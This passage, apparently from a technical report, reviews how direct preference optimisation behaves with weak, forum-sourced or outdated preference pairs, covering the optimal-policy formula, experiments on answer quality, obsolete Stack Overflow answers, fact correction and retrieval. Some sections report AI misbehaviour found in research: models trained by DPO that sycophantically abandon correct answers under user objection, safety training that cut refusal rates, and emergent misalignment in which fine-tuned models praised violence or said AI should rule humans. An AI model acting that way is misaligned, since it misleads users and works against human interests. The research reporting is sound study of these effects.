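Pan and colleagues worked out which model would minimise the DPO loss if training could run to perfection. For a question $x$, let $\pi_w$ be the distribution of the preferred answers in the data and $\pi_l$ that of the rejected ones. Assuming that the two answers in a pair are independent of each other, the best model is

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

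A model trained with direct preference optimisation gives more probability than the reference model does to answers that are more common among the preferred answers than among the rejected ones. This holds even if people's choices don't follow the Bradley–Terry model.

Suppose a medical assistant already tells patients when to seek urgent care in 90% of its answers. On the forum, 60% of preferred answers and 30% of rejected ones do so. With $\beta=1$, the formula multiplies the weight of answers that include the advice by 60/30, from 0.9 to 1.8, and the weight of the others by 40/70, from 0.1 to about 0.057. The trained model therefore gives the advice in 97% of its answers. SFT on the same preferred answers would pull the share down towards 60%.

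If the team keeps the preferred forum answers but replaces the rejected ones with the model's own answers, the advice becomes more common among the rejected answers than among the preferred ones, so DPO trains the model to leave it out.

| Training | Advice in preferred answers | Advice in rejected answers | Trained model, $\beta=1$ | Trained model, $\beta=0.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on forum answers | 60% | – | 60% | 60% |
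| DPO, forum over forum | 60% | 30% | 97% | 99% |
| DPO, forum over the model's own | 60% | 90% | 60% | 20% |

Pan and colleagues emphasise a special case of the formula. With $\beta=1$ and rejected answers from the reference model, the trained model reproduces the preferred answers. They add that one can't reasonably expect a model to write much better answers than the preferred ones. But the formula allows this when the rejected answers are even worse, as in the second row of the table.

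### Changing one side of the pair

To test the theory, Pan and colleagues gathered five answers to each of 41,633 UltraFeedback questions and ranked them from best to worst by their reward model scores. In one series of runs, they kept the best answer as the preferred one and varied the rejected answer. In the other, they kept the worst answer as the rejected one and varied the preferred answer. In AlpacaEval, a chat benchmark, an AI judge compares answers, and the scores here are corrected for length. The last column averages the AlpacaEval score with scores on four tests of mathematics, knowledge, truthfulness and following instructions.

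| Pair | Mean score, preferred | Mean score, rejected | AlpacaEval | Average of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | – | – | 12.7 | 54.5 |
| Best over high | −0.93 | −3.22 | 33.6 | 62.0 |
| Best over medium | −0.93 | −4.18 | 34.2 | 62.8 |
| Best over low | −0.93 | −4.90 | 34.5 | 62.8 |
| Best over worst | −0.93 | −8.54 | 36.5 | 64.3 |
| High over worst | −3.22 | −8.54 | 30.9 | 62.5 |
| Medium over worst | −4.18 | −8.54 | 26.7 | 60.2 |
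| Low over worst | −4.90 | −8.54 | 25.8 | 59.8 |

Raising the quality of the preferred answer from low to best added 10.7 points on AlpacaEval, while lowering the quality of the rejected answer from high to worst added 2.9. However, a better preferred answer also widens the quality gap between the two answers when the rejected answer stays the same, so the 10.7 points combine the effect of a better answer with the effect of a wider gap.

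A further experiment varied the quality of the preferred answers and their gap over the rejected ones separately. With the gap held at about 3.5 points on the reward model's scale, raising the preferred answers' mean score from −5.15 to −2.98 increased the AlpacaEval score from 24.3 to 33.0. With identical preferred answers, widening the gap from 1.9 to 3.5 increased it only from 31.6 to 33.0. This is good evidence that, once a clear gap exists, improving the preferred answers matters more than widening the gap. The smallest gap tested was 1.3 points, so the experiment doesn't show that a model can learn without one.

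The last row of the table is at least as relevant to forum data. Pairs that preferred a low answer to the worst one still raised the average from 54.5 to 59.8, more than half the improvement from the best pairs. But low-over-worst pairs from a second set, which had 4,603 questions from Open Assistant 2, lowered the average to 53.5. The preferred answers in those pairs scored only −7.0, about 1 point above the rejected ones, so either their low quality or the small gap could explain the drop.

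### Learning from two weak answers

Geng and colleagues removed from UltraFeedback the answers written by models about as strong as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct or stronger, then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the rest. SFT on the preferred answers lowered its average on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, as one would expect from imitating weaker models. DPO on the same answers, paired with still weaker ones, raised the average from 63.9 to 64.5, a small improvement but a score 8.4 points higher than with SFT.

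Geng and colleagues showed the mechanism more clearly in a deliberately artificial experiment, where they measured an answer's quality by its number of bold section headings. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct wrote 5.9 headings on average, and they trained it on answers with fewer.

| Training | Headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| SFT on answers with 3 headings | 4.4 |
| DPO, 3 headings over 2 | 81.1 |
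| DPO, 2 headings over 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO, 3 headings over 3 | 6.1 |

The model learned to add more headings rather than to use three, and it turned almost every word into a heading. This is an impressive demonstration of learning from a difference, but also a warning, because nothing in the pairs indicated when to stop.

For a realistic test, Geng and colleagues rebuilt the preference data for Tülu 3, the assistant trained from Tülu-3-8B-SFT. The original data used answers from models with up to 72 billion parameters, and having GPT-4o rate them cost about $10,000. The researchers kept the questions but had one small model write all the preferred answers and an even smaller one write all the rejected answers, so they did not have the answers rated.

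| Training data for Tülu-3-8B-SFT | Benchmark average of the model writing preferred answers | Average after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2, 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Original Tülu 3 pairs | – | 63.0 |

The 3-billion-parameter Qwen model is weaker than Tülu-3-8B-SFT on average, but it scores about twice as high on the MATH benchmark (63.1 against 31.2). Tülu-3-8B-SFT's rise to 42.6 on MATH after training may therefore come from seeing better mathematics. The Llama pairs are stronger evidence that the preferred answer need only be better than the rejected one. The Llama model that wrote the preferred answers scores 75.7 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, slightly below Tülu-3-8B-SFT's 76.0, yet training on these pairs raised Tülu-3-8B-SFT's score to 81.5.

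Preferred answers still had to reach a minimum quality. Geng and colleagues paired seven Qwen models in every combination to make 21 data sets, and found that the model writing the preferred answers should not be much weaker than the model in training. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen scored 11.4 points lower on average than Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the model in training. Using its answers as the preferred ones added about 2 points, a third of the gain from the 3-billion-parameter model's answers. Above this minimum, results improved as the quality gap between preferred and rejected answers widened to about 0.55 on a five-point scale rated by GPT-4o, then levelled off.

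Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report in *Decomposing the Delta* that the approach also works for reasoning models. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on pairs of unchecked solutions from two weaker models. It did about as well on mathematics as with verified pairs from the much stronger DeepSeek-R1, whereas SFT on the weaker models' solutions made it worse. In another test, all four combinations of right and wrong solutions improved the model's mathematics score slightly, from about 71.1 to between 71.9 and 73.0, even when a wrong solution was preferred to a right one. Lee and colleagues conclude that much of the signal is in the reasoning rather than the final answer. But the gains from preferring wrong solutions to right ones also suggest that part of a small improvement can come from the training itself, whichever answer it favours.

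### What the coverage theorem leaves out

Pan and colleagues' coverage theorem seems to rule out some of these results. According to the theorem, a step of DPO training doesn't change the probability of an excellent answer that appears in none of the pairs, so DPO cannot promote good answers that are missing from the data.

The proof assumes that training can adjust each answer without affecting any other. A real language model computes all its probabilities from the same parameters, so a step that favours one cautious answer usually favours other cautious answers too, including ones that nobody has written. The theorem therefore leaves out generalisation, which is the main reason for training a model on examples. In the headings experiment, the data certainly contained no answer with 81 headings.

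*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* provides a less artificial example. It measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user objects. For Olmo 3, the rate was 12% after SFT and 35% after DPO on its pairs from Qwen3-32B (preferred) and Qwen3-0.6B (rejected). Swapping the labels reduced the rate to 0.6%. Yet the researchers found no pair in the data in which a model abandoned a correct answer after an objection. Qwen3-32B does so 22.5 times as often as Qwen3-0.6B, and the trained model evidently learned this difference from unrelated answers.

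Geng and colleagues offer a mathematical account that does include generalisation, although only for a simple classifier. Let $\alpha_c$, $\alpha_r$ and $\alpha_0$ measure how closely the source of the preferred labels, the source of the rejected labels and the model in training agree with the truth, with 1 for perfect agreement. Training can improve the model if

$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0\,s,$$

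where $s$ measures how far the difference between the two sources points in the same direction as the model's existing errors. The left side is the gap multiplied by the room for improvement. If the sources' errors are unrelated to the model's, $s$ is usually close to zero. With at least 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of random pairs of sources that are 70% and 60% accurate would improve a model that is already 80% accurate.

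Once generalisation is taken into account, the two studies mostly agree that the preferred answers can be weaker than the model, but not far weaker, and that there must be a real gap in quality between preferred and rejected answers. They seem to differ on whether quality continues to matter above the model's own level. Geng and colleagues found little further benefit there, while Pan and colleagues found that moving from high-quality to the best preferred answers raised the average test score from 62.5 to 64.3. AlpacaEval accounts for a little over 60% of that rise. The average of the other four tests rose by only 0.8 points, which is closer to levelling off. Pan and colleagues don't report how Tülu-3-8B-SFT's own answers score on their quality scale, so it is unclear exactly which of their groups of answers were weaker than the model.

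### Differences other than quality

Using one source for every preferred answer and another for every rejected answer has a drawback, which Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, studied in October. If the preferred source uses some stylistic feature in a share $p_c$ of its answers and the rejected source in a share $p_r$, a rule that looks only at this feature picks the preferred answer with accuracy

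$$\tfrac12+\tfrac12\,|p_c-p_r|.$$

If physicians use bullet points in 10% of their answers and a model does so in 80%, for example, the rule "no bullet points" is right 85% of the time. DPO can then greatly lower its loss without the model learning any medicine, and more pairs from the same two sources won't help.

Curci and colleagues compared pairs of answers from two fixed models with pairs that an AI judge had chosen from many models' answers to the same questions. The judged pairs raised a 1-billion-parameter Olmo model's average score by 4.80 points. The pairs from two fixed models lowered it by an average of 0.14 points, although the model learned to tell preferred from rejected answers more accurately. For one pair of models, a simple classifier could perfectly separate the answers to mathematics questions by their formatting. Drawing answers from nine models without a judge improved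 the average score for three of four trained models, but scores stayed well below those from the judged data.

This contradicts Geng and colleagues' success with two fixed sources, and the reason isn't clear. Curci and colleagues trained different and mostly smaller models on other questions, and used a version of the loss that corrects for length. Other results are also mixed. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) reports that training a stronger model to prefer a 7-billion-parameter search model's answers to those of the 3-billion-parameter version lowered the stronger model's score by 1.3 points on questions that require several steps. In *Olmo 3* (2025), DPO raised the 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's score from 67.8 to 75.1 on a coding benchmark but lowered it from 77.9 to 75.9 on an instruction-following test.

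A poor result from DPO can come from the training setup rather than the preference pairs. The *Instella-MoE Technical Report* (2026) describes reusing the Olmo 3 pairs and at first getting a model that was worse than it had been after SFT. The report attributes this to a mechanism that balances work between parts of the network. With the mechanism switched off, training on the same pairs improved the model's answers and preserved its reasoning.

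An advantage of forum data is that both answers in a pair come from the same large population of users, so no single author's habits mark the preferred answer. Votes can still favour a style, such as longer answers, but the trained model can more easily learn style instead of quality from a dataset that always prefers a physician's text to a model's text.

### Borrowed answers and the model's own

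Answers from another model can do harm even when they are good and correctly labelled. In *Aligning CodeLLMs with Direct Preference Optimization*, Miao, Gao and colleagues (2024) had two programming models write eight solutions to each of many problems. They ran the code against unit tests and paired a solution that passed with one that failed, which gave about 3,000 pairs. They trained each model once on its own pairs and once on the other model's. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

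| Model and pairs | MBPP | MBPP+ | HumanEval | HumanEval+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQwen1.5, before DPO | 78.3 | 66.7 | 82.9 | 77.4 |
| CodeQwen1.5, own pairs | 80.4 | 68.8 | 87.8 | 82.9 |
| CodeQwen1.5, borrowed pairs | 79.9 | 68.3 | 86.0 | 79.9 |
| DeepSeek-Coder, before DPO | 74.3 | 65.1 | 76.8 | 70.7 |
| DeepSeek-Coder, own pairs | 76.5 | 67.7 | 78.7 | 73.2 |
| DeepSeek-Coder, borrowed pairs | 73.5 | 64.0 | 77.4 | 69.5 |

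After training on CodeQwen's pairs, DeepSeek-Coder scored lower than before on three of the four benchmarks. CodeQwen was the stronger model on all four, so weak preferred answers don't explain the drop. But the losses were small, amounting to two of the 164 problems on HumanEval+. CodeQwen improved with borrowed pairs, though less than with its own. The experiment supports using on-policy data where possible, but it doesn't show that borrowed answers usually do harm.

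Pan and colleagues mixed the model's own answers into the training data, using them for 10% of the UltraFeedback questions. This raised the AlpacaEval score from 34.5 to 39.4 when the preferred answers were good, but only from 25.8 to 27.7 when they were poor. Increasing the share to 20% brought no further benefit, and truthfulness fell by about 2 points with the good answers.

The effect of DPO also depends on whether the model's own answers are the preferred or the rejected ones. Pan and colleagues show that if the preferred answers are fixed and the rejected ones always come from the current model, DPO is almost the same as SFT on the preferred answers. A model can't make everything it writes less likely at once, so lowering the probability of randomly sampled answers on average doesn't move it in any particular direction. This leaves only the effect of making the preferred answers more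 likely. In their experiment, this kind of DPO scored 37.6 on AlpacaEval and SFT scored 35.8.

The medical team could use a physician's answer as the preferred one and its model's current answer as the rejected one. This would work if the physicians wrote excellent answers, but the brief replies that doctors often leave on public websites would teach the model to be brief. Having physicians rank two of the model's own answers avoids this problem, since both are at the model's level.

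### When both answers become less likely

Both answers in a pair can become less likely while the DPO loss improves. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found this decline even on pairs the model hadn't trained on.

In forum data, a middling answer may be preferred in some pairs and rejected in others. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) shows that DPO raises an answer's probability only if its true chance of winning exceeds the chance that the current model implies. If an answer wins 60% of its comparisons but the model implies 70%, training lowers its probability.

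The probability of a preferred answer can also fall when the data contain a single pair. In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) trained small models on one question with one-word answers. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and much of the lost probability went to "Yes".

A language model represents each word as a list of numbers. A simplified example with two numbers per word shows how this can happen. Suppose "No" is (−2, 1), "Never" is (−3, 0) and "Yes" is (2, 1). To favour "No" over "Never", training moves the model's internal state in the direction of their difference, (1, 1). Each word's score changes by the inner product of its numbers with that direction.

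| Word | Calculation | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| No (preferred) | −2 + 1 | −1 |
| Never (rejected) | −3 + 0 | −3 |
| Yes (not in the pair) | 2 + 1 | +3 |

"No" is now further ahead of "Never", as the loss is designed to ensure, but "Yes" has gained the most. "No" and "Never" both express refusal, so subtracting one from the other removed most of what they had in common and left a direction towards agreement.

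The same thing can happen with full answers. Razin and colleagues used DPO to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, and its refusal rate on a safety benchmark fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Probability had moved from the preferred refusals to harmful answers. They prevented this by removing the pairs whose two answers had the most similar internal representations, which worked better than adding an SFT term to the loss.

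This is a reason for some caution with expert corrections. When two answers differ only in a dose, training concentrates on the mistake, but because the answers are so similar, it could also lower the probability of both and raise that of a third dose that is just as wrong. The team should therefore track the probability of the preferred answers during training and check what the model writes, rather than rely on the loss.

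Only two of the 21 data sets that Geng and colleagues tested made Tülu-3-8B-SFT worse, and in both, the probabilities of the preferred and rejected answers fell. These two data sets paired answers from the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model with answers from its 32- or 14-billion-parameter versions. The researchers suspect that the decline is especially harmful when both answers are much better than the model's own, because training then suppresses good behaviour. If they are right, the decline should do less harm when both answers are worse than the model's own, as in many forum pairs.

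### Forum answers below the model's level

The Reddit finance experiments fit this account quite well. SFT on the preferred forum answers lowered the human ratings of the two models that were already assistants, while DPO alone hardly changed their ratings. But raters judged those models about as good as the forum answers, and a model from 2026 is probably much better than them.

Geng and colleagues found that the benefit shrank when the preferred answers came from a source much weaker than the model being trained. None of the experiments here compared forum answers in medicine or finance with those of a current model. The team could do this cheaply for medicine by having physicians compare a hundred preferred forum answers with the model's own. If the physicians nearly always choose the model's, the forum answers are probably too weak for the pairs to be useful in broad training.

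The gap between preferred and rejected answers also has to be in the right direction. In the classifier analysis, training fails when that gap matches the errors the model already makes. Forum votes could well create this problem. If voters reward confident answers and the model is already overconfident, DPO would make it more overconfident, no matter how many of the preferred answers are also slightly more accurate.

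A team that uses weak forum pairs would do better to skip SFT and go straight to DPO, with forum answers as both the preferred and the rejected responses. The standard advice is to run SFT on the preferred answers first, which makes sense when those answers are good. When they are worse than the model's own, SFT weakens the model before DPO begins, as Geng and colleagues measured.

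## Outdated and false answers

Skipping SFT doesn't help if the preferred answer was right when people voted for it but is wrong now. For example, a programming answer from 2014 with 400 votes might recommend a function that the library has since replaced, while an answer from 2025 that recommends the replacement has 5. Any rule that ranks answers by votes makes the 2014 answer the preferred one. The logarithmic formula of Askell and colleagues gives it a score of 9, compared with 3 for the new answer, or 4 if the person who asked accepts it. Because votes never expire, the new answer would need about ten years to catch up even if it gained 40 votes a year and the old one gained none.

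Votes like these produce a systematic error, because an answer's text reveals its age. Suppose the old function beats the new one in 25 of 30 similar pairs, odds of 5 to 1. Training that minimised the DPO loss on these pairs would multiply the model's odds of using the old function rather than the new one by $5^{1/\beta}$. If the odds were originally 1,000 to 1 for the new function, they would become about 10,000 to 1 for the old one with $\beta = 0.1$. With $\beta = 0.5$, they would still be 40 to 1 for the new function. A higher $\beta$ therefore limits the damage, but it equally limits what the model learns from correct pairs.

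The Stanford researchers' timing rule for Reddit would discard the pair because the earlier answer has the higher score. That removes the wrong label but doesn't make the 2025 answer the preferred one. The rule also doesn't help when both answers are old.

### How many forum answers are out of date

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow*, searched comments on Stack Overflow, the Stack Exchange network's programming site, for words such as "deprecated" and "outdated". They found 52,177 answers that someone had apparently flagged as obsolete, and a manual check suggested that about 75% of these were. The flagged answers made up only around 0.2% of the site's 23 million answers at the time. This is a minimum, because most readers who find that an answer no longer works presumably leave without commenting.

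A narrower test in the same study suggests how large the gap could be. It covered 21,591 answers that mention an RFC, a numbered document that defines an internet protocol. Newer documents had replaced the ones cited in 10,793 of these answers, or half, and users had updated only 611. An answer can cite a superseded document and still give good advice, and protocols are an unusual subject, so 50% isn't a reliable estimate for the whole site. But the figure is based on the official list of replacements, so it doesn't depend on whether anyone complained.

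Votes and acceptance offered little protection against obsolete answers. Accepted answers made up 44.1% of those flagged, and the researchers found no case in which the asker had switched to accepting a different answer. Users had updated 20.5% of the answers in a hand-checked sample of 669 obsolete ones.

Filtering by date would also miss many obsolete answers, because a recent answer can recommend an old method. Commenters flagged 58.4% of the obsolete answers within 24 hours of posting, so these were probably obsolete from the start. The true share is probably lower, since an answer gets most of its attention on the first day, and one that goes out of date years later may have no readers willing to comment.

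Nearly 64% of the obsolete answers in the sample still worked for people using the older version of the software. The 2014 answer may be better for them, but a preference pair doesn't usually record a version or a date. A model trained on the pair therefore learns that one function is better than the other, but not which users this is true for.

Some documentation goes out of date slowly. *Still Fresh?* (2026) tested whether the 2025 versions of code repositories related to LangChain, a fast-changing library for building AI applications, still supported the facts needed to answer questions from 2023 and 2024. They supported all but one, although some of the material had moved to a different repository.

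### Corrections in the comments

Comments often contain the correction an answer needs. *RAG-Reflect* (Shanto, Asaduzzaman and Ngom, 2026) describes a Python answer from January 2011 that used the `compiler` module. In December 2018 a commenter pointed out that Python 3 had deprecated the module and named its replacement. The answer changed in September 2022. Earlier research cited in the paper found that only about 5% of comments lead to an edit.

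A data set of only answers and votes leaves out corrections to those answers. These could be quite valuable, because the original and corrected answers make a natural preference pair, with the corrected version preferred. In *Towards Better Answers*, Mai, Gao and colleagues (2024) collected 78,317 such edits to Java answers, along with the comments that prompted them. They did this to train a model to update posts, but the same material would also suit DPO.

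Finding the right edits took expert labour. Two researchers, each with more than ten years of Java experience, judged 5,000 cases on whether the edit did what the comment had asked. They found that it did in only 27% of cases, and the work took one of them 128 hours and the other 177. A model trained on their decisions then selected the 78,317 edits with a precision of about 81%, so nearly a fifth of them probably don't match their comments. The researchers also submitted 50 of their updating model's edits to Stack Overflow, and the site's maintainers accepted 21.

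### Models repeat old code

Using the model's own answers doesn't avoid the problem, since models learned from the same outdated code. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Meet Library Evolution*, gave seven models 28,125 unfinished pieces of Python code. When a model completed the code with either the deprecated function or its replacement, it chose the deprecated one 25 to 37% of the time. That share was 70 to 90% in code originally written with the deprecated function and 9 to 18% in up-to-date code.

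Current models were surely trained on more recent libraries than the models in that study, which included GPT-3.5, but every model still has a training cutoff. If both answers that a team samples from its model use the deprecated function, ranking them can't help, so an expert has to correct them.

### Medicine, law and ageing expert data

Physicians' answers go out of date as well. Beta blockers were once routinely prescribed after a heart attack, even for patients whose hearts still pumped normally, but guidelines have since withdrawn or narrowed that advice. *Stale-Document Poisoning* (Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger, 2026) includes this change among 317 reversals in medicine, law, software and the rules of online platforms. A physician who preferred an answer recommending the drugs under the old guideline ranked the pair correctly, but the same label became wrong when the advice changed.

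Guan, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge*, built a test from successive versions of clinical guidelines. Each of its 721 questions offers the current recommendation, an outdated one, two plausible wrong options and "I don't know". GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 70.7% of the time and the outdated one 15.1%. For the much smaller Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 54.9% and 25.3%. Accuracy declined gradually for more recent guidelines, with no sudden drop at a model's training cutoff. Guan and colleagues suggest that this is because older guidelines appear more often in the training text. If so, a new recommendation remains at a disadvantage for years.

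In law, the right answer depends on which version of a provision applied at the relevant time, as Prior, Schultz and Grabmair (2026) point out in *Asking For An Old Friend*. A lawyer asking about a 2019 contract may need the old rule, so writing the date into the question would be better than always deleting outdated pairs.

Expert-curated data is at a disadvantage when answers become outdated. Anyone can comment publicly on a forum answer to say that it no longer works, but a private set of physicians' rankings stays unchanged until its owner pays for a review. A physician would need 100 hours to check 3,000 pairs at two minutes each, roughly the pace of the slower Java annotator.

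A team can reduce this work by recording the guideline and its date with every pair, so that when a guideline changes, the team reviews only the pairs that depend on it. An example from programming gives some idea of the effort. Wang, Huang and colleagues needed about three working days to list 247 replaced functions from five years of release notes for eight Python libraries. Two people did this independently and a third settled their disagreements. Medicine has no equally tidy release notes, and someone still has to decide whether a changed recommendation reverses the preference in a particular pair.

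### Fewer new forum answers

Forums now produce much less new material to replace the old. *From Competition to Collaboration* (Fono, Ziser and Ben-Porat, 2026) cites a 25% fall in Stack Overflow posts within months of ChatGPT's release in late 2022. By December 2025 the site was receiving only a few thousand new questions a month, down from around 200,000 at its peak in 2014. Answers about a library released this year may therefore never collect as many votes as answers about older libraries have.

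The remaining questions tend to be harder, according to research that Fono and colleagues cite, presumably because people ask a chatbot first. Harder questions could make better training data, but in simulations with real Stack Exchange questions, the ones that models were most uncertain about often weren't the most viewed. Questions with few readers get few votes, so the labels are likely to be least reliable on the questions that could teach a model the most.

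Reddit is still large and active, but its data has become harder to obtain. The company began charging for large-scale access in July 2023, sold licences to Google and OpenAI in 2024, and sued Anthropic in June 2025 over alleged scraping. The Reddit data used for the finance and history assistants ends in 2022. A team that downloads a free Reddit dataset today may well be training on tax thresholds and interest rates from several years ago.

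### Can training on preferences correct a fact?

In theory, DPO can promote a fact that the model hardly ever states. In the formula for the best model, with $\beta = 0.1$, a one-point advantage in score multiplies an answer's probability by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, so an answer the model gives once in a million times would rise to about 2%. It is harder to get the model to use the fact outside the examples it has seen.

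The most direct test comes from programming. For *CODESYNC*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2025) collected 220 functions whose parameters had changed. They had a language model write an old and an updated call for each of 3,300 pieces of real code. They then trained five models on ten of these pairs per function, with the updated call as the preferred answer, and tested them on other code that used the same functions. The table reports BLEU scores, which measure how closely a completed call matches the correct one on a scale from 0 to 100.

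| Model | Before | SFT | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.0 | 18.3 | 24.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 5.9 | 18.0 | 23.4 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 6.0 | 25.0 | 26.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 6.0 | 25.3 | 24.1 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 8.4 | 31.6 | 26.5 |

Both methods taught the models something about the new calls, and DPO did better than SFT on three of the five. But the scores remain low, and BLEU doesn't measure whether the code runs. Results were weaker on multiple-choice questions about the same functions. DPO raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 28.5% to 33.4%, where guessing among the four options would give 25%. DeepSeek-Coder's fell from 31.3% to 6.4% because it stopped following the instructions.

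In a further test with Qwen2.5-7B, ten pairs per function were enough, and more added little. Writing ten pairs for one function is manageable, but a team would have to write new ones for every change. The old and new calls in these pairs differed only in the parameters that had changed. Forum answers differ in many other ways, so a model can learn to favour the preferred answer without learning the fact. This may partly explain why training on r/AskHistorians discussions didn't improve recall of the facts in them, and why Ivison and colleagues found that factuality scores barely varied across 14 preference data sets.

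Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *Style-Debiased DPO*, separated storing a fact from retrieving it. They first continued pretraining a model on many paraphrases of the source documents, then built preference pairs that favoured a reference answer over the model's own. In about two thirds of these pairs, the model's answer was factually correct and differed from the reference only in style. Ordinary DPO made those correct answers less likely along with the wrong ones, and accuracy did not improve.

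Their remedy was to have a language model check each rejected answer. If it was wrong, they trained on the pair as usual. If it was right, they swapped the labels and gave the pair a weight of

$$w = \frac{p}{1-p},$$

where $p$ is the share of pairs with a wrong rejected answer. With two wrong answers in every five, the weight is 2/3. Two ordinary pairs then push towards the reference style with a total strength of 2, and three swapped pairs push away from it with a strength of $3 \times 2/3 = 2$. The pushes cancel at the start of training, leaving mainly the difference in facts. This version did raise accuracy on questions about long stories, and needed a few dozen times fewer training tokens than further pretraining would have needed for the same gain. On a test of facts that change over time, the two-stage method reached 98.2%, giving the old or the new fact depending on the period in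 question.

The result is encouraging for using DPO to bring out facts that the model has already stored. It is another reason for the medical team not to pair every physician's answer with one of the model's own, because many of the rejected answers would be medically correct.

SFT has a different problem with new facts. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) sums up several controlled studies in which fine-tuning a model on facts it didn't know made it invent more. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), a model that had learned that a fictional city with a realistic name was in Greece began to make mistakes about real cities such as Milan. This didn't happen when the city had a meaningless code instead of a name, which suggests that new facts interfere with similar ones already stored. Self-distillation, which keeps the model's outputs close to what they were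 before, reduced the damage. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) instead adds a few facts the model already knows towards the end of training.

The risk may be greater with expert answers than with forum answers, because specialists are more likely to write things the model doesn't know. It arises mainly in the SFT stage that usually comes before DPO.

Making a model drop an old fact is no easier. Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned*, tested eight ways to stop three small programming models from using deprecated functions. Their version of DPO trained the models to prefer "I don't know" to the outdated code. It suppressed the old functions less than the most aggressive methods did, but preserved more of the models' other abilities. Functions deprecated after a model's training data ended were considerably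 harder to remove, yet a team would most want to remove these because the model has had the least chance to learn their replacements.

### Looking facts up instead

For facts that change, the usual alternative is retrieval, in which the system searches a collection of documents and puts the relevant ones into the model's prompt. When a guideline changes, someone replaces the document and leaves the model unchanged. Ahmed and colleagues found that models followed an up-to-date document in 97 to 100% of trials without extra training.

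Models follow outdated documents too. In the same study, a single outdated document turned 30% of Llama's correct answers and 37% of Qwen's into wrong ones. Those shares rose to 66% and 75% when the prompt included an instruction to follow the document. Even GPT-5.5, a strong model, abandoned 74 of 83 correct medical answers in a smaller stress test.

Giving the models the dates helped only a little. But once the prompt also stated when the old recommendation had stopped applying, the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model switched to the current answer in all 50 test cases, and the 70-billion-parameter Llama in at least 47. The experts' time may therefore be better spent marking expired documents than re-ranking old answers.

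In the guideline test, one set of search tools raised GPT-5's accuracy on current recommendations by 5.6 points, while another lowered it by 3.2. Guan and colleagues describe a case in which the system retrieved the right guideline along with conflicting pages, and the model answered wrongly.

In programming, a model also has to turn the retrieved information into working code. *When LLMs Lag Behind* (2026) reports that models given only a short description of a changed function adopted the change 74.6% of the time, and that 42.6% of the resulting code ran. Full documentation helped but didn't solve the problem. Changed parameters were harder to handle than outright replacements, because the models tended to revert to the old usage.

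Training and retrieval can work together. *ReCode* (2025) used reinforcement learning to teach a model to apply whatever update appears in its prompt. Preference pairs could do the same if each question included the current guideline and the preferred answer followed it. These pairs would stay useful after the guideline changed because they would teach the model to use the document provided rather than remember one recommendation.

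### When wrong advice spreads to other subjects

Outdated advice usually harms only answers on the same subject, but training on deliberately bad advice can have wider effects. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues used SFT to train GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security holes that the answers didn't mention. The model then sometimes praised violence or said that AI should rule over humans when asked about unrelated matters. It gave such answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original model gave none. The effect disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for the same insecure code for a class, so the apparent intention behind an answer evidently mattered as well as its content.

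Turner, Soligo and colleagues (2025), in *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, got similar results with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports tips. Up to 40% of their models' answers to general questions were misaligned, and the effect appeared even in a model with 500 million parameters.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers varied the share of wrong answers in training data on subjects including health, law and car maintenance. Broad misbehaviour appeared once that share reached roughly 25 to 75%, depending on the subject. A few hundred good examples largely reversed it. A version of the insecure-code study published in *Nature* in January 2026 reports misaligned answers in up to 50% of cases for a more capable model.

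Some forum sets could contain 25% wrong answers, but they are only loosely comparable to the data in these experiments. Most of the experiments used SFT on deliberately wrong answers, often ones that would hurt the person asking. The 2014 programming answer was meant to help, and it worked at the time. DPO also trains on the contrast between two answers, so a pair of equally outdated answers does not specifically train the model to favour bad advice. The closest parallel in forum data would be a board whose voters regularly prefer reckless advice to careful advice, as might happen on a trading forum. A team using such a forum should also test its model on questions outside finance.

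## Comparisons of data sources on the same model

The medical team would learn most from an experiment that uses DPO to train two copies of one model, one on physicians' pairs and the other on forum pairs, with the same medical questions and number of pairs. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment in medicine or any other specialised field. The SocialFinanceQA study tested several training methods on forum data alone, and the PsyCoPref study compared counselling pairs with general ones but not with pairs based on votes. The WorldPM study by Wang and colleagues compared forums only with each other.

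Ivison and colleagues (2024) came closest to a direct comparison of expert-curated and forum data when they trained the same model separately on each of 14 preference data sets. Newer studies compare forum answers with AI-written ones, or add ratings from the public to forum votes.

### Fourteen data sets on one model

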